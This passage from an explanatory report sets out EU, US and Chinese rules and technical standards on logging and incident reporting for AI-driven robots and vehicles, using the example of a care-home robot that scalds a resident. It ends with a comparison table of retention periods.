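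The Act also requires technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years. It includes the system's design and changes to it. An investigator could use it to learn which versions the company had released, but might still need the log to find out which one was running at 2.0 s.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act divides the duty to keep logs between the provider, which is the company that sells the system under its own name, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it, such as a care home. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

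The words "under their control" matter when the planner runs on another company's servers. If the robot's manufacturer never stores the messages, and the planner's developer deletes them after 30 days, the manufacturer may have nothing to keep. Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Since the July amendments, a breach can lead to a fine. A manufacturer could use that agreement to require the planner's developer to keep every message for six months.

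Neither duty is certain to apply to machines after the move. The Commission must carry over the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log retention by providers, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it need not carry over articles 25 and 26. Unless it does, a care home may have no duty under these rules to keep its robot's logs, and the planner's developer may have no duty to help the manufacturer.

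A person who uses a robot at home has no such duty under the AI Act either, because the Act's definition of a deployer, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, excludes personal, non-professional use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept this exemption. The provider still has duties, but only for logs it controls, and a home robot might store its logs on board.

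Older designs may stay exempt from the new requirements for years. A manufacturer that sold one unit of a high-risk design before the start date can keep selling identical units until it significantly changes the design. A medical robot that first went on sale in July 2028 could therefore still reach hospitals in 2030 without an article 12 log. It is unclear from the amended text whether replacing the planner with a newer model would count as a significant change.

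### When someone must report an incident

A scald might also trigger a report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious harm to property or the environment, among other things. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting, includes this definition. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded from the draft's examples that the Commission intended the reporting duty to be broad.

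The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the time limits, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread breach of people's rights

The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. A deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

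Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring the provider, which has to investigate, to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the jug incident, this should stop the manufacturer from overwriting the original planner with a retrained one to see whether the fault goes away. The rule covers alterations made as part of an investigation, so it may not stop the planner's developer from sending every customer a routine update the next morning.

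For medical robots, the reporting duty in article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported through the existing system for medical devices. The July amendments to the Act did not postpone article 73, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start in 2027 and 2028, so the article has little to apply to until then.

Separately, article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. If a robot's planner were one of those models, its developer might have to report the scald, but article 55 does not require anyone to keep the robot's logs.

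### What the Machinery Regulation adds in 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It already contains recording rules of its own, which do not depend on the Commission's later additions. Annex III, which sets out its safety requirements, includes two with fixed periods:

- Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that ensures a safety function. The data must remain available for one year after collection.
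- A machine must be able to log interventions in its software and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. That log must cover five years from each upload.

A machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to that software, whether legitimate or not. These are the most specific recording duties that a care-home robot is likely to face before 2028, and they would help investigators with part of the jug incident. If safety software enforced the 15 N force limit, the version log could show whether someone had changed that software after sale. If the planner served a safety function, its decision to skip the check might belong in the one-year record.

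The regulation requires neither record for a planner without such a function. An investigator could then have a complete history of the safety layer but no record of why the robot set off with the jug. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* similarly concludes that the regulation as a whole sets a minimum level of safety for robots but does not regulate them comprehensively.

Access to both records is also limited. They exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements, and a national authority must make a reasoned request to see them. It is unclear whether a court could order the manufacturer to show them to an injured resident.

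According to *Physical AI*, a guide to rules for robots by the law firm CMS, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited security weaknesses, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product's software. That list could help an investigator find out which planner software a manufacturer had built into the robot, but not what that software did.

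### How an injured person can get the evidence

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) can make missing or withheld evidence expensive for a manufacturer, though it doesn't specify what to record. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Sidley points out that the new directive expressly treats software as a product, and that complying with the AI Act does not protect a company from a claim.

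The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
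3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
5. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant has to show that they are likely.

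The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the jug incident, the resident's lawyer could ask for the planner's message and the model's version. If the manufacturer had both but refused to hand them over, the court would presume that the robot was defective. If the manufacturer had never recorded them, it would have nothing to disclose, so the second rule would not apply. The third rule might apply, because the directive's introduction gives the example of a product without the means of logging that the law requires. If the logging rules did not cover the planner, the resident would have to rely on the fifth rule.

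These rules give a manufacturer reasons both for and against keeping full logs. A full log could prove that the planner received the score of 0.58 and skipped a required check, which would support the resident's claim. Without a log, the manufacturer would find it harder to rebut a presumption or show that another company's component was at fault. For a careful manufacturer, the reasons to keep logs probably outweigh the reasons against, because it expects most of its logs to help it.

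The directive also lets a court presume that the robot as a whole was defective and order compensation without deciding whether perception or the planner failed. The manufacturer then has to work out which layer failed if it wants to recover money from that layer's supplier. The planner's developer can also be liable to the resident if the planner was defective and made the robot defective.

Required retention periods can be much shorter than the time allowed for bringing these claims. An injured person generally has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually lasts ten years from the product's sale. A provider that followed the AI Act's six-month minimum could lawfully delete the log of the jug incident long before the resident's family went to court.

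Two other EU laws may help them act sooner. The Data Act gives the user of a connected product a right to data that the product generates and that the manufacturer can readily obtain. A care home could request its robot's joint positions and motor currents and pass them to an investigator. The right does not cover information that a company derives with its own complex algorithms, so it might not include the perception system's classification of the jug as empty. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the resident could ask for a copy of their personal data, including images of them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to both laws were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

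### A test on hospital cleaning robots

In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) translated these duties, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, into audit criteria for robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The robots learn to control their movements through reinforcement learning and don't use a language model as a planner, but three of the difficulties they identify would also affect a care-home robot.

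Much of the evidence in an audit before sale comes from simulation. A company can show that its robot behaved safely in thousands of simulated ducts, but this doesn't guarantee safety in a real one. Lucaj and colleagues conclude that this gap makes existing audit methods insufficient, because those methods were designed mainly for AI that runs only as software and for models that learn from labelled examples. An audit before sale therefore can't replace a log of what the robot did in the hospital.

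The learned control policy is also opaque. If a cleaning robot tore a duct, a record of its safety decisions might show that no safety limit had been triggered. The investigator would still need the policy's inputs and outputs to learn whether the policy had located the duct wrongly or moved the robot badly. If the policy served no safety function, the Machinery Regulation would not clearly require those inputs and outputs to be recorded.

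Responsibility is also spread over several organisations, and the policy's developer, the robot's manufacturer and the hospital may each hold part of the evidence. When Lucaj and colleagues examined the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the main duties of both providers and deployers seemed likely to apply to such a robot. Since July, a hospital using one may fall outside article 26 of the AI Act, and the contract between the companies may decide who keeps the logs. Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped most when it began early in development, which is also when a manufacturer can most cheaply add a recorder or negotiate access to a supplier's records.

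### The United States: detailed rules for cars, few for robots

US law has no general equivalent of article 12. Its most developed reporting rules concern vehicles. Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report a crash if the system was active within the 30 seconds before it and at least one of three things happened: someone died or went to hospital, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed. The report form includes a field for the version of the driving system, though companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. The order does not require companies to submit the software's internal record, such as the changing labels that the NTSB obtained after the Tempe crash.

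A separate regulation, Part 563, covers event data recorders in light vehicles. Manufacturers don't have to install one, but any recorder they do install must store certain values, including speed and braking, for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten, with compliance originally due from September 2027. The data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access them. Investigators could learn what the car did from even the longer record, but not which layer of its software produced the decision.

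Neither rule applies to a care-home robot. If the robot injured a care worker, the employer would have to tell OSHA within 24 hours of a hospital admission or within eight hours of a death. Employers must keep injury records for five years, and workers and their representatives can see them. But these records describe the injury and the task, as in the four-sentence entry on the robotic arm, and employers need not include anything from the machine's log. The rules cover only workers, so the employer would not have to record or report a scald to a resident.

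For robots in private homes, the closest rule is the Consumer Product Safety Act. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests either a defect that could create a substantial hazard or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure can take up to ten working days to investigate. The company must report what it knows, but the Act does not require it to record what the planner received.

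Civil courts fill part of the gap. In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve them. If a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the court can order measures to offset the harm to the other side's case. If it destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the court can presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. A resident's lawyer should therefore write as soon as possible to ask the care home, the manufacturer and the planner's developer to preserve their logs, since each may be deleting them on its own schedule.

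### China: a recorder for cars and guidance for humanoids

China also has firmer recording rules for vehicles than for robots. A mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new types of automated vehicle since 1 January 2026. It requires a data storage system that records events such as activation of the driving system, requests for a person to take over, and collisions.

For humanoid robots, the authorities have relied more on guidance and plans. In July 2024, industry bodies published guidelines in Shanghai that call on manufacturers to set up risk warnings and emergency responses. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, including a part on safety and ethics. The framework lists the standards China intends to have but does not itself require operators to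 keep logs. A requirement to save the remote control's commands would have been more useful than either document after the kicks in Urumqi and Xiangyang.

### Technical standards

A standard can supply detail that a law leaves out, but companies usually have to follow it only if a law, regulator or contract requires them to. The five standards below relate to logs in different ways.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 sets out how to design and install industrial robots safely, including requirements for their safety functions. It can help a manufacturer work out which decisions belong in the Machinery Regulation's one-year record. However, it does not specify how to record what a planner does, and it does not cover care-home robots because they are not industrial robots.

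**ISO 13482** covers personal care robots. Temel notes that it requires a documented risk assessment, which could show whether anyone had considered hot liquids. The assessment is made before the robot goes on sale, so it can't record what happened at 2.0 s.

**IEEE 7001**, a standard published in 2022, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including accident investigators. A care home could write a required level into its contract, which may be the quickest way to get a useful recorder while the law is incomplete.

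**UN Regulation No. 157** is a binding rule for cars that can keep their lane without a driver's attention. It requires them to have a data storage system for automated driving, which records events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres. The system must hold at least 2,500 events, roughly six months of use, and it must be possible to identify the software version present at each one. Article 12 has no such requirement to link events to versions. But Regulation No. 157 requires timestamps to be accurate only to within a second, so in the jug incident, where the slip and the scald were half a second apart, the log might not show which came first.

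**ISO/IEC 24970** is meant to deal directly with AI system logging, and could eventually supply the detail that article 12 lacks. It reached the formal draft stage in 2025. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) already lists it among the references for checking technical documentation. A company that follows the standard will be legally presumed to meet article 12 only if the EU publishes a reference to it as a harmonised standard. Until then, robot developers could still use it as a guide, provided they check that it covers what passes between the planner and the other layers.

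### The rules side by side

The periods below are minimums, and "authorities" means the national bodies that enforce each law.

| Rule | Who must keep or report what | How long, or by when | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028; not directly for machines) | Providers and deployers keep the automatic logs they control | Six months | Authorities, on request |
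| EU AI Act, article 73 | Providers report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive | Authorities |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | Manufacturers make machines able to record decisions of safety software | One year | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers make machines able to log software interventions and safety-software versions | Five years from each upload | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
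| EU Product Liability Directive (products sold after 9 December 2026) | Companies disclose relevant evidence they have | No retention period | The claimant, by court order |
| EU Data Act | Manufacturers share product data they can readily obtain | No retention period | The user, and anyone the user chooses |
| US crash reporting order | Companies report crashes of automated vehicles | Five days for serious crashes | NHTSA, and the public in part |
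| US Part 563 | Manufacturers that fit a vehicle recorder make it store speed, braking and other values | Five seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | The owner; others with consent or a court order |
| US workplace rules | Employers record and report workers' injuries | Records five years; reports 8 or 24 hours | OSHA, workers and their representatives |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Manufacturers and sellers report dangerous defects | 24 hours | The Commission, which limits publication |
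| UN Regulation No. 157 | Manufacturers equip cars to store automated-driving events and identify software versions | 2,500 events, or about six months | Depends on national law |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Manufacturers equip automated vehicles to store driving-system events | Depends on the type of event and storage | Depends on national rules |
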